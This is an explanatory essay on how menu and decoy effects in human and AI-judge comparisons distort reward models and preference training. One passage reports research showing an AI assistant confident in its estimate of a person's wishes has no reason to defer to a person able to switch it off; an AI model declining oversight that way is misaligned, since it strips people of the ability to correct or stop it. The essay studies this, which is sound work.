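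He also asked 23 graduate students to think aloud. One student, who had rated distance as far more important than variety in a supermarket, first chose the nearest shop. The student then noticed that the third shop was both closer and better stocked than the second, and switched to the third even though it was farther away than the nearest. Choices like this were common. When students chose a target without starting from the attribute they cared about most, only 39 per cent of their choices agreed with the priorities they had stated earlier, compared with over 80 per cent of other choices.

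The switch was a mistake by the student's own stated priorities. But those priorities may have been only a guess, and the student may have had no ranking of the two shops. In that case, it was fine to use the second shop as a tie-breaker, but the choice contains no information about how good the shops are. Under either reading, a developer has no reason to put the choice into a reward. Raters who expect someone to check their work are in a similar position to the students who expected to defend their choices, and may favour replies that are easy to defend.

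### Normalisation, comparison and attention

Some neuroscientists think that menu effects come from the limited range of signals a brain can send. In divisive normalisation, the brain divides each option's value by a constant plus the total value of everything on the menu:

signal for option i = v(i) / (c + sum of all values on the menu).

Suppose two snacks are worth 10 and 8, and c is 2. Their signals are 0.50 and 0.40. If we add a snack worth 5, the signals for the first two fall to 0.40 and 0.32. Their order is unchanged, but the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.08, so random noise in the brain will more often lead the person to choose the snack worth 8 over the one worth 10.

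One explanation is that a person has a fixed ranking but makes more mistakes on longer or richer menus. If so, a fixed score is the right target for training, and the sensible remedy is to show raters fewer replies at a time. But this simple version can't explain why a decoy would help one option in particular. *Context-dependent choice and evaluation in real-world consumer behavior*, by Otto, Devine and colleagues, reports an analysis of choices on the review site Yelp and an online experiment in which divisive normalisation fitted people's choices well. Evidence from snack choices is less consistent. One study found that people choose the best option less often when the worst option is more appealing, but Spektor and colleagues report a failed replication and a reversal in a similar setting.

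Tversky and Simonson proposed a different model in 1993, which Rieskamp and colleagues set out. Each option has a fixed value, plus a bonus for how it compares with every other option on the menu. The bonus is

advantages / (advantages + disadvantages),

where large disadvantages count for more than their size. Suppose three cameras score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1) for picture quality and cheapness. Let a disadvantage of 1 point count as 2, and a disadvantage of 2 points count as 6. If a shopper compares the middle camera with either of the others, both cameras get a bonus of 1/(1 + 2), or 0.33, so neither is ahead. When the two extreme cameras are compared with each other, each gets only 2/(2 + 6), or 0.25. With all three on the menu, the middle camera therefore has a total bonus of 0.67, and the others have 0.58 each. The shopper takes the compromise.

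Whether this is an error depends on what the disadvantages represent. The presence of the sharper camera makes the cheap one worse for a shopper who will always regret giving up sharper pictures, but not for one who will forget the other cameras within a week. The model fits both cases equally well. It doesn't predict the similarity effect, just as elimination by aspects doesn't predict the compromise effect.

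Most current theories include attention, according to *Theories of Context Effects in Multialternative, Multiattribute Choice*, a review of models that describe how a decision develops over time. Huber and colleagues had already suggested that a decoy might work by drawing attention to the attribute on which the target is better. They also considered whether a very poor decoy widens the range of quality on the menu, so that a gap of 20 points looks smaller when quality runs from 30 to 70 than when it runs from 50 to 70. A worse decoy should then have a larger effect, but decoys with a quality of 30 had no larger effect than those with 40. Trueblood and Holmes (2023), in *Attentional Dynamics and Context Effects*, use attention to explain why the effects are so unstable, since changing the layout changes what people look at.

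If attention is the cause, an added option can make judgments better or worse. Suppose two replies about a medicine differ in whether they mention a dangerous interaction, and raters overlook the difference. A third reply that discusses the interaction at length would improve their judgments by making them notice it. A third reply full of spelling mistakes might instead draw their attention to spelling. The vote shares could shift by the same amount in both cases, so the developer would have to look at what raters noticed to tell them apart.

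None of these explanations makes the attraction effect seem like the choice of Sen's guest, who leaves the last apple and would still defend doing so after learning exactly how the menu affected the decision. People probably wouldn't defend paying an extra 80 cents for beer if they learned they had done so because of a bottle they never wanted. Asking whether people would defend their choice doesn't settle every case, though, because a shopper might defend a general policy of taking the middle option when they know little about a product.

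### Judging one option or two

Adding a second option can change which one people value more. In 1996, Christopher Hsee, a behavioural scientist, asked people what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries. One had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. People who saw only one dictionary offered an average of $24 for the smaller one or $20 for the larger one. People who saw both offered $19 for the smaller one and $27 for the larger one.

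Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to evaluate alone. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously a defect. When people see the dictionaries together, they can compare the numbers of entries, so they give that attribute more weight, even if their values haven't changed.

Developers ask some raters to score a single reply and others to choose between two. If people judge replies the way they judge dictionaries, raters who see one reply will give more weight to things they can judge without a comparison, such as tone and spelling. Raters who see two will notice when one explanation covers twice as many cases as the other. A reward model trained on single scores could therefore rank two replies in the opposite order from one trained on comparisons, even if every rater was careful.

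Comparing options side by side gives raters more information, and the comparison deserves trust when that information concerns something that matters whether or not anyone notices it, such as the correct dose of a medicine. But Hsee later argued, with Jiao Zhang, that people comparing options side by side also exaggerate differences that they would barely notice when living with one of them. A chatbot's user normally sees a single reply, so if one joke is slightly funnier than another, raters who see both may record a clear preference that makes no difference to any user.

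The same reversal occurs when fairness is involved. In a 1992 study by Max Bazerman and his colleagues, most people who compared two settlements of a dispute preferred receiving $600 while the other person received $800 to both receiving $500. When people judged one settlement at a time, most found the equal split more acceptable. Someone judging the unequal settlement alone compares their $600 with the other person's $800, while someone who sees both settlements can also compare it with the $500 they would otherwise get. It isn't obvious which judgment a developer should use. The preference for the equal split might be envy that disappears on reflection, or a sincere concern for equality that the chance of an extra $100 pushes aside.

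### Verdicts, policies and trolleys

The options most like chatbot replies are ones that people read and judge for their content or morality. Researchers have studied these much less than beers and gambles, and their findings are mixed.

Some effects carry over to serious decisions. In 1996, Mark Kelman, Yuval Rottenstreich and Tversky gave people legal cases and found that people favoured a verdict more when it was in the middle of the available options. A prosecutor could exploit this by adding a more serious charge that no jury would accept. Researchers have also reported attraction effects in choices between job candidates, between public policies and, among physicians, between medications. However, these studies describe options in a few short facts, so they are more like the beer experiments than like a page of advice.

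Added options can also change moral judgments. In 2015, Alex Wiegmann and Karina Meyer used a version of the trolley problem in which the only way to save several people is to kill one heavy man. People were more willing to approve of killing him when the dilemma included further options. As with Hsee's dictionaries, the shift alone doesn't show whether the extra options helped people see a consideration they had missed or only made a terrible act look moderate by comparison.

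There seems to be no comparable body of evidence on people choosing between long written answers to the same question. The experiments with films and pictures, and Yang and Lynn's difficulty with realistic descriptions, suggest that attraction effects should be weak with such answers, because a rater who has to read three paragraphs may not notice that one reply is worse than another in every way. A similarity effect is more likely, because it appears even when people have only a quarter of a second to decide or a vague impression of the options. If it occurs, near-copies of a good reply would split its votes even though no one's ranking had changed.

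Decoys could matter more when developers generate several replies from the same model, as they often do, because some of these replies are nearly identical except for an added mistake. A rater can easily tell which reply in such a pair is better, and Huber, Payne and Puto said the attraction effect needs this condition. If the rater also sees a third, quite different reply, the better member of the pair may win votes it wouldn't have won in a direct comparison with the third.

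## What happens to a learned reward when the alternatives change

Adding a near-copy of a popular reply to the menu can cause a reward model to rank the original below a less popular reply, even if nobody's opinion of any reply has changed. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) were the first to show this for chatbot training, in *RLHF and IIA*. It happens because the formula that turns choices into scores assumes that the odds of choosing one reply over another are the same on every menu that contains both (ratio independence).

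### Two near-copies and one rival

Suppose 60 per cent of people want an informative reply and 40 per cent want a short one. Each person is indifferent between replies of the kind they want, and prefers any of them to the other kind. A menu contains two nearly identical informative replies and one short reply. The people who want an informative reply pick one of the two at random, so each informative reply gets 30 per cent of the choices and the short reply gets 40 per cent.

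With enough data, the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry formula to longer lists, reproduces these three shares exactly. The ratio of exp(r) for two replies then equals the ratio of their shares, so

exp(r(short)) / exp(r(informative)) = 0.4 / 0.3

r(short) − r(informative) = ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29.

The short reply gets the highest score, so a chatbot that maximises the score learns to give short replies, although most people want informative ones. If the menu had contained only one informative reply, the choices would have split 60 to 40 in its favour. The short reply's score minus the informative reply's score would then have been ln(0.4/0.6) = ln(2/3), or about −0.41, which correctly puts the informative reply ahead.

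Xu and colleagues conclude that human preferences for text violate "independence of irrelevant alternatives", by which they mean ratio independence across a population. As with the commuters and the red and blue buses, each person has a fixed ranking, and the error arises because the data mix two groups with different tastes. If everybody wanted an informative reply, the two nearly identical informative replies would still split the votes, but the short reply would get none.

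### When the majority loses

Developers often generate the replies on a menu by sampling from the model they are training. Xu and colleagues worked out when the error occurs in that case. Let n be the number of replies on each menu, and let ζ be the share of the model's replies that are of the kind the majority wants. With enough data, the reward favours the minority's kind whenever the majority's share of the population is less than

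F = (ζ − ζⁿ) / (1 − ζⁿ − (1 − ζ)ⁿ).

The denominator is the chance that a menu contains both kinds of reply. Menus with only one kind provide no information about which kind people prefer. F is the average share of replies on mixed menus that are the majority's kind. If every reply had the same score, people would choose the majority's kind at rate F. When they choose it less often, the fit has to give it a lower score than the other kind.

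Suppose 80 per cent of the model's replies are of the majority's kind and each menu has four replies. The threshold is then F = (0.8 − 0.4096) / (1 − 0.4096 − 0.0016) = 0.663, so the reward favours the minority's kind if fewer than 66.3 per cent of people hold the majority view. The threshold is 60 per cent for menus of three and 76 per cent for menus of eight. For pairs it is exactly 50 per cent whatever the mix of the two kinds of reply, so the majority's kind always gets the higher score.

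A model that already gives most people what they want is therefore more vulnerable, because its menus contain many similar versions of the popular reply. Xu and colleagues simulated a population in which 60 per cent of people preferred one kind of reply, and a model that produced that kind 80 per cent of the time. After training on pairs of replies, the model almost always produced that kind, but after training on larger menus it almost always produced the kind the minority preferred. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a chatbot on people's choices without a separate reward model, failed in the same way.

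These thresholds depend on the assumption that people are indifferent between all replies of the kind they want. With real replies, one informative answer might be clearly better than the others and get most of the votes from people who want information, which would make the error smaller.

### One question about Oppenheimer

Xu and colleagues also tested a real reward model, using the question "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" GPT-3.5 tended to give a short answer and GPT-4 a more informative one. One training set had 800 pairs, each with one reply from each model, and the other had 800 menus, each with one reply from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

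GPT-4 also simulated the raters. It was instructed to choose the best concise answer 30 per cent of the time and the best answer for someone trying to learn more 70 per cent of the time. It chose a GPT-4 reply in about 70 per cent of cases in both formats. The reward model correctly predicted about 70 per cent of choices between new pairs after training on pairs, but fewer than 50 per cent after training on menus of four, which is worse than guessing.

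The formula predicts this result. GPT-4 wrote 75 per cent of the replies on the longer menus, but the simulated raters chose its replies only 70 per cent of the time, so the fit has to score them about 0.25 (ln(9/7)) lower than GPT-3.5's. If the raters had chosen GPT-4's replies 80 per cent of the time, the order would have been correct. The experiment confirms that a real reward model makes the error when the theory predicts it. But Xu and colleagues used instructions to create the two groups of raters, so it is unclear how often human raters would produce the same conditions.

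Longer menus occur in practice. A model may suggest several messages to a customer service agent, who sends one, and the developer can use that choice as training data. Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting such choices into pairs might help, but this depends on how the developer splits them. If the developer records the chosen reply as beating each of the others, then in the example with three replies, the short reply beats the first informative reply on 40 per cent of menus and loses to it on 30 per cent. On the remaining 30 per cent, people chose the second informative reply, so no result is recorded between the short reply and the first informative one. The odds are still four to three in favour of the short reply, and the fitted scores are the same as before.

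Full rankings of the replies, like those InstructGPT's raters gave, solve this problem. Everyone who wants an informative reply ranks both informative replies above the short one, so each of them beats the short one by 60 to 40.

Some training methods can go wrong even when people compare replies only in pairs. Inclusive learning aims to make a chatbot give each kind of reply as often as people prefer it. It scores each reply by the logarithm of the chatbot's probability of giving it. Suppose the majority's answer can be worded in 10 ways and the minority's in 100. If 60 per cent of people prefer any wording of the majority's answer to any wording of the minority's, training makes each wording of the majority's answer 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the minority's. The chatbot then gives the majority's answer only 15/115, or 13 per cent, of the time. Xu and colleagues expect the method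 to favour long replies, because there are more ways to word them.

### Adding green to red and blue

An extra option can also reverse a result when raters see only two options at a time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people prefer red to green and green to blue. The other three prefer blue to red and red to green.

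If the data contain only red and blue, blue wins 60 per cent of the comparisons and gets the higher score. Adding green gives these results:

| Colour | Wins against red | Wins against blue | Wins against green | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Blue | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Green | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Tang and colleagues proved that Bradley–Terry scores rank options by their average win rate when every pair is equally common, so red now comes first. The best-fitting scores predict that 58 per cent of people prefer red to blue, but 60 per cent actually prefer blue.

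Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested this on copies of Gemma 2, a small language model, using 2,048 simulated comparisons. They trained a reward model on the comparisons and used its scores to train the chatbot to name a favourite colour. When the data included only red and blue, the chatbot almost always answered "blue", but when green was added, it almost always answered "red". When trained with a method that compares answers directly instead of scoring each one, the chatbot chose blue both times.

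The error Xu and colleagues describe came from near-copies that split the majority's votes on longer menus, and asking about pairs removed it. In the colour example, only the set of comparisons the developer collected changes, and there are no near-copies or longer menus. Blue would have stayed first if the developer had collected each comparison with green less than half as often as the one between red and blue.

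Maura-Rivero and colleagues count the switch to red as a failure because most people prefer blue to both other colours. Someone could defend red as a compromise, since nobody ranks it last and two of the five people rank blue last. But anyone making this defence must also justify including green. If the developer had instead added a colour that everyone ranked below both red and blue, blue would have kept the highest score, even though people's views of red and blue would have been the same.

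### Near-copies in real votes

Both of these examples use simulated choices. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) looked for a similar problem in 1.8 million votes by visitors to Chatbot Arena. Many of the 129 language models are close relatives, such as two versions of one model. Voters can compare relatives on the few details where their answers differ, while comparing very different models is partly a matter of taste. Votes between relatives should therefore be more one-sided than a single score for each model predicts.

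Votes between related models were more one-sided than their scores predicted. Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their 7,797 decisive votes, but their results against other models implied only 60.3 per cent. For two versions of one model, votes were as one-sided as the formula would predict if the gap in score were 37 per cent larger, which would turn a predicted 70 per cent into about 76 per cent. The equivalent increase in the gap was 26 per cent for different sizes of the same generation and 12 per cent for other models from the same laboratory.

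The size of the effect depends on how ties are counted, and ties were more common between related models. Counting each tie as half a win reduces the 37 per cent to 19 per cent. Correcting for the effect hardly changed the order of the leaderboard. This fits the earlier evidence that single scores summarise Arena votes well on average, but it is less reassuring for a laboratory that wants to know how much better its new version is than the old one.

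Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the same error could occur in reward models, which score individual answers to a given prompt, because the training data often mix pairs of answers from one model with pairs from different models. They don't claim to have found it there. The Arena data also can't separate disagreement between voters from the effect of similarity on each voter's judgment.

### AI judges with three or more options

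Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to compare outputs. These AI judges can supply the reward for training another model, and researchers can show them many menus cheaply.

Bakshi and colleagues gave four AI judges menus of three answers, some of which included a near-copy of another answer. When they combined the choices for all prompts, the near-copy drew choices mostly from the answer it resembled. This shifted the log odds by 0.10, but ratio independence predicts no shift. In the bus example, the odds doubled, which is a shift of 0.69. The effect was smaller for individual prompts and was clear for only two of the four judges, so differences between prompts may explain some of it.

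A more serious problem is a judge that changes its ranking when a worse option appears, which violates menu independence. *One Worse Image Flips the Winner* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested five openly available AI judges for this. For each image-generation prompt, a judge saw the three images that people had ranked highest, A, B and C, plus a decoy. The same judge considered the decoy worse than A and B, both when rating each image alone and when comparing them in pairs.

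Under Sen's condition alpha, adding a decoy image must not change which of the other images wins. In one case, the judge Qwen3-VL-32B picked A from three images, then switched to B when the researchers added an image made for a different prompt, which the judge had rated 1.1 out of 10.

Judges can also change their answers because of trivial differences in the input. To measure this, Chang and colleagues made as many as fifty copies of one decoy, with tiny changes in position and brightness, and added them one at a time. They did the same with an equal number of different decoys. The table shows how often the winner depended on which image they had added.

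| Judge | Different decoys | Copies of one decoy | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.1% | 9.0% | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 39.5% | 17.1% | 22.4 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 33.6% | 10.1% | 23.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 45.3% | 18.1% | 27.2 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 46.4% | 17.6% | 28.9 |

The differences are large, but they come from trying about fifty decoys on each set of images. Adding one decoy to the original three images changed the smaller Qwen judge's pick 26.8 per cent of the time, compared with 26.2 per cent for one slightly altered copy and 22.4 per cent for a grey square. So almost any extra image can change these judges' picks, and a search through many images finds more that do. The effect was also much weaker when the original images differed more in quality. The larger Qwen judge's difference fell from 22.4 to 8.8 points when the originals were the images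 that people had ranked first, fifth and ninth.

A common remedy for unstable judges is to show the same images in several orders and average the answers. Averaging made the larger Qwen judge less sensitive to the near-identical copies but hardly changed its sensitivity to different decoys, so the difference between the two sensitivities rose slightly, to 24.7 points. For the smaller Qwen judge, the difference fell only from 31.1 to 26.3 points.

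A check on Claude Opus 5.5 was inconclusive. The decoys that worked best on the smaller Qwen judge changed Claude's pick in 15.8 per cent of sets, but simply repeating the question changed it in 18.3 per cent. Chang and colleagues could not search for decoys tailored to Claude, because the search requires access to a model's internal probabilities.

AI judges of text have a similar problem. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) asked two Llama 3 models to rank replies A, B and C, then replaced C with another reply, D. The order of A and B reversed in 7.1 to 17.0 per cent of cases. The study had no control for random changes, so some of these reversals might have occurred anyway. Chang and colleagues included such a control when they had the smaller Qwen judge rank three written answers to questions about images. The judge's choice depended on which decoy they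 added for 45.9 per cent of questions, compared with 9.7 per cent for trivially altered copies.

### Asking about two at a time

If a third image can change a judge's verdict, one remedy is to show the judge only two, but order still matters. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that judges from four model families reversed 55.4 per cent of their verdicts when two answers swapped places. Random guessing would reverse only 50 per cent, so position must have had a systematic influence.

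Chang and colleagues' method, Swap-Pair, shows a judge each pair in both orders and adds up the log odds. Suppose a judge favours A over B by 0.5 in log odds, but adds 1 to the log odds of whichever image comes first. The log odds for A are 1.5 when A comes first and −0.5 when B comes first, so the judge picks B in the second case. Adding the two cancels the advantage of coming first and gives 1, which is positive, so A wins.

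Pairwise results can still form a cycle. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and the sizes of the wins put A first. A new image D then beats A but loses to B and C. Counting wins would now put B and C ahead of A, with two wins each to A's one. Swap-Pair first removes any image that loses to a rival that also beats everything the image beats. C beats both D and A, the only image D beats, so Swap-Pair removes D and A still wins. Chang and colleagues prove that adding an image like D never changes the winner, as long as the judge's verdicts on the other pairs stay the same. On all five judges, the difference between decoys and copies fell to 1.4 points or less.

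They then used the smaller Qwen judge to train an image generator. The generator produced eight images for each prompt, and training reinforced the ones with higher rewards than the rest. The table shows how often a separate model of human preferences rated the trained generator's image above the original's.

| How the judge supplied the reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ranked all eight images together | 55.0% |
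| Rated each image alone | 56.2% |
| Ranked all eight together, averaged over eight orders | 62.1% |
| Compared pairs in one order | 62.6% |
| Compared pairs in both orders, counting verdicts | 63.2% |
| Compared pairs in both orders, adding log odds (Swap-Pair) | 66.4% |

People also preferred the images from Swap-Pair training to those from training on a single joint ranking in 58.6 per cent of 1,500 judgments. Each training step took nearly twice as long because it required 56 queries to the judge for each group instead of one.

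Removing the influence of third images explains only part of this improvement. Averaging over orders produced more than half of the gain between the first row and the last, although it left the judge sensitive to decoys. Rating each image alone automatically satisfies menu independence, but it did barely better than the joint ranking because the ratings were too coarse to separate similar images.

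The Swap-Pair reward also isn't menu independent. In training, an image's reward is the share of the other seven images it beats, with a tie counting as half a win, so the same image gets a higher reward in a weaker group. A third image can't influence the judge's comparison of two others, but it still affects the reward each of them gets.

Some evidence also counts against relying on pairwise comparisons. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote replies that a judge had ranked lower so that they sounded more confident, more elaborate or more flattering, without changing their content. The judge switched to the rewritten reply in about 35 per cent of direct comparisons, but when it scored each reply separately, the order changed in only 9 per cent of cases. When two replies followed instructions equally well, judges scoring them separately gave them the same score at least 84 per cent of the time,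 but judges comparing them directly rarely declared a tie.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found that GPT-5 chose better between two replies when it compared them directly than when it scored each separately. Across 7,000 pairs, separate scores tied in 59.8 per cent of cases and achieved 21.1 per cent of the possible improvement over choosing at random. Direct comparisons tied in 3.9 per cent of cases and achieved 61.2 per cent of that improvement. Where the separate scores tied but the reference labels favoured one reply, direct comparison picked that reply 78.5 per cent of the time.

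These results are compatible. Comparing two replies makes a judge more sensitive to small differences, as it did for people comparing music dictionaries. This helps when the replies differ in quality but does harm when they differ only in tone. A judge may also apply different standards to different pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* found that writing one set of criteria for each question and using it for every pair of replies substantially reduced this problem.

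### Judges' errors and people's values

When an AI judge switches from A to B because of a grey square, there is little reason to think the switch reflects anyone's values. Chang and colleagues looked at another kind of switch, where showing the same images in a different order changed the judge's pick. On a benchmark with human ratings, people's average ratings of the two picks differed by 0.48 points on a five-point scale, compared with a 0.62-point gap between the best image for a prompt and a random one. The judge was therefore often switching between images that people considered noticeably different in quality.

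The resemblance to human decoy effects is also limited. In the beer experiments, a decoy drew people towards a particular product. Chang and colleagues mostly measured whether the judge's pick changed, and ordinary images that they had not selected for being worse changed it about as often as decoys did. People might be equally unstable when choosing between four similar images, but the study did not test this.

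A stable judge is also poor evidence that human values are menu independent. If a judge sees only two replies, a third cannot influence its comparison, even when a person would have good reason to consider it. Chang and colleagues accept that a strong new option may legitimately change how the others compare, so they used only decoys that the judge considered worse. A third reply can reveal an important difference between A and B that a judge comparing only those two might overlook, as in the example of the medicine's dangerous interaction. The developer could have the judge read every reply, write its criteria, and then apply them to each pair, but an irrelevant reply could then influence the criteria.

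## Whether a machine can be trained without one scale

Showing raters two replies at a time keeps a third reply from influencing their verdict, but standard training still needs a verdict on every pair. Some raters would rather say they can't compare the two. Developers usually discard that answer or don't offer it, although researchers have begun to design training methods that use it. Other methods still rank every pair but drop a different assumption behind the single score.

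### What happens to "I cannot compare these"

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues published an influential method for training machines on human comparisons. According to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026), the method counted an "equal" answer as half a vote for each option and left out any pair that the rater couldn't compare.

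A Bradley–Terry model still ranks a pair of replies when their comparison is left out of the training data. Suppose every rater says they can't compare replies A and B, but 90 per cent prefer A to some third reply and 80 per cent prefer B to it. The model then scores A about 2.2 points above the third reply and B about 1.4 points above it. A therefore scores 0.8 points more than B, and the model predicts that 69 per cent of people would choose A over B.

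Other datasets force raters to pick a reply. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, worked out what a machine learns from such choices. They suppose a person judges options by two utilities, such as helpfulness and safety, and has no settled way of weighing one against the other. When forced to choose, the person uses whatever weight comes to mind, which varies around some average from one choice to the next.

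The earlier replies show this effect. A scored 9 for helpfulness and 2 for safety, A+ scored 9.5 and 2, and B scored 3 and 8. Suppose the person's weight on helpfulness varies around an average of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The person always picks A+ over A, because A+ is better at every weight, but picks A+ over B only when the weight is above 0.48, which happens 58 per cent of the time. At the average weight, A+ leads both A and B by 0.25 points. Under a model with one scale plus random error, the person therefore seems to notice a 0.25-point difference every time when comparing A+ with A, but hardly at all when comparing A+ with B.

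Benavoli and colleagues give an approximate formula for the chance of picking x over y:

Φ( average lead of x / (τ × |lead on the first utility − lead on the second|) ),

where Φ is the S-shaped curve of the normal distribution and τ measures how much the weight varies. The denominator is largest when x is much better on one count and much worse on the other. The person therefore looks like someone with a single scale who makes most of their mistakes on hard trade-offs, even though they have made no mistakes at all.

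The misreading could affect how much a machine relies on people. Benavoli and colleagues study an AI assistant that can act on its own, do nothing, or defer to a person who can switch it off. They prove that the assistant never gains by deferring if it is certain what the person wants and believes the person makes errors. They also simulated 1,000 cases in which an assistant learned from 30 choices containing ordinary random errors, and the version that kept only a single best estimate of the person's utility never deferred. Such an assistant would have the same reason not to defer if it learned from forced choices between incomparable options.

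This result depends on the person wavering. Someone who settles every hard comparison by the same habit, such as picking the longer reply, would look consistent, and the machine would be trained on the habit as if it were a value. An assistant that tracks its own uncertainty might still defer. Benavoli and colleagues recommend both tracking uncertainty and letting people report that they can't compare. In a small artificial example with two hidden utilities, they let the chooser keep both options, and from 100 such answers a learning program recovered utilities that fitted the choices.

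### Language models that fill in missing rankings

When language models replace human raters, it matters whether they recognise a comparison that has no answer. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model gpt-oss-120b. They gave each model a person's ranking of single items and asked which of two bundles the person would prefer.

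Suppose someone ranks an apple above a banana, a banana above a cherry and a cherry above a date. The ranking doesn't settle whether they would prefer an apple and a date to a banana and a cherry, because the apple ranks above both items in the other bundle and the date ranks below both. On questions like this, all four models nearly always picked the bundle containing the top-ranked item, even when that bundle held one item and the other held 20. Few answers mentioned that this choice rested on an assumption.

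Hosseini and colleagues gave the models a list of pairwise comparisons and asked about a pair that wasn't on it. The right answer depends on whether a chain of listed comparisons connects the two items. Claude and Gemini often ranked the two items when no chain existed, sometimes by counting how many items each one beat. GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b more often stopped searching early and called items incomparable when a chain did connect them.

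Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several options helped on many questions, but it also led Claude to choose it for some pairs that the list did settle. Letting the models write code made them do worse on bundles. They wrote their assumption into the program and answered every unsettled bundle question wrong.

These four models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, so the error rates may have fallen. The test also concerns missing information rather than a missing preference, since the person in the example presumably knows which bundle they want. But a model that fills in a ranking without saying so when it lacks information would probably do the same when the person has no ranking. A developer who replaced human raters with such a model would receive a verdict on every comparison, with no sign of which ones the model had made up.

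### A training method with four possible answers

Drago and colleagues treat "I cannot compare them" as information about the rater's values. The rater sees two options and can answer that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that they are incomparable. To explain these answers, the model gives each option a hidden utility for each of several objectives, such as one for helpfulness and one for safety. Let δ be the list of differences between the first option's utilities and the second's, with one entry for each objective. Each answer then gets a score:

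first is better: (sum of δ) / 2

second is better: −(sum of δ) / 2

equally good: α

incomparable: γ × (spread of δ) + β

The spread is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between each entry in δ and the average entry. With two objectives, it equals the gap between the two entries divided by √2. The probability of each answer is the exponential of its score divided by the sum of the exponentials of all four scores. The constants α and β set how readily the rater answers "equal" and "incomparable", and γ sets how much a conflict between objectives raises the probability of "incomparable".

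With only one objective and no "incomparable" answers, the formula reduces to Roger Davidson's 1970 extension of the Bradley–Terry model, which allows ties. If there are also no ties, it reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

The table applies the formula to the earlier replies, using their ratings as the hidden utilities and setting α to 0.5, β to −1 and γ to 0.5. It also includes reply D, which scores 5 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, making it worse than A on both.

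| Comparison | First better | Second better | Equal | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and D | 81% | 1% | 11% | 7% |
| A+ and A | 31% | 19% | 40% | 11% |
| A and B | 3% | 3% | 6% | 88% |
| A+ and B | 4% | 2% | 5% | 89% |

Replacing A with A+ hardly changes the comparison with B, as in the small-improvement argument. A Bradley–Terry model can produce both this pattern and a clear preference for A over D only if it gives B about the same score as A.

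The formula is less strict than a rule that ranks one option above another only when it is at least as good on every objective, because a large gain on one objective can outweigh a small loss on the other. With γ at 0.5, "better" becomes more likely than "incomparable" once a large gain is about six times the size of the loss. Raters' answers determine this threshold, so the developer doesn't have to set it in advance.

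The model also contains an ordinary score. The odds of answering "first is better" rather than "second is better" are exp(sum of δ), which is the Bradley–Terry formula with each option's total utility as its score. So if the model is right, a developer who discards the "equal" and "incomparable" answers and trains a standard reward model on the rest will recover the correct totals. This is a partial defence of Christiano's approach. But the developer loses the record of which comparisons involved a conflict, and without it, a total that puts A+ slightly above B cannot be distinguished from any other narrow lead.

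### What the extra answer costs

Training is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so that going downhill from any starting point leads to the lowest value. With the new answer, "incomparable", the loss can't be convex, because it can be higher halfway between two points than at either of them. In the example, the chance of answering "incomparable" is 88 per cent when the first reply leads by 6 points on helpfulness and trails by 6 on safety, and the same when the leads are reversed. The loss for that answer is 0.13 in both cases. Halfway between them, the two replies are equal on both counts, the chance of answering "incomparable" is only 9 per cent, and the loss is 2.4.

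Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, the loss can't be convex under any model, not just their own, that makes "equal" the most likely answer for identical options and "incomparable" the most likely for options in extreme conflict. Training can therefore settle at a local minimum that isn't the lowest one. Their guarantee for this case allows for an error that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. For two objectives, they give a method that finds the best fit by solving many convex problems separately, but nobody has found an efficient equivalent for three.

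The developer must also decide how many objectives there are. Drago and colleagues assume that an engineer knows the relevant criteria and explains them to the rater. This assumption is plausible for a car that must be fast and safe, but less so for a chatbot that answers questions about grief, tax and poetry. Finding the smallest number of objectives that could explain a set of comparisons is computationally intractable in general.

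Even when a developer assumes the right number of objectives, the answers may not be enough to identify them. The formula uses only the sum and the spread of the differences. With two objectives, these determine both, but not which is which or how large the conflict between them is. With three or more, the objectives can be mixed into new ones in infinitely many ways that keep the same sums and spreads, and so predict the same answers. A developer might then train on a blend of safety, honesty and politeness while believing it to be safety.

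The method produces a set of policies, or rules for choosing actions. No policy in the ideal set is worse than another on every objective, and somebody still has to pick one. Drago and colleagues guarantee that the method can always find the policy with the highest total utility, but their guarantees for the other policies are weaker with three objectives and ensure nothing with four or more. They illustrate the method on a small grid world, which is much simpler than training a chatbot.

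Drago and colleagues distinguish people who can't compare two options because their objectives conflict from people who are confused or lack information, and their model covers only the first group. But Nielsen and Rigotti's participants often answered "don't know" when symbols hid the payments from a gamble. If the model were trained on such answers, it would misclassify people who just couldn't work out the payments as having conflicting objectives. A developer could reduce this problem by asking raters why they couldn't compare two replies.

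### What other methods give up

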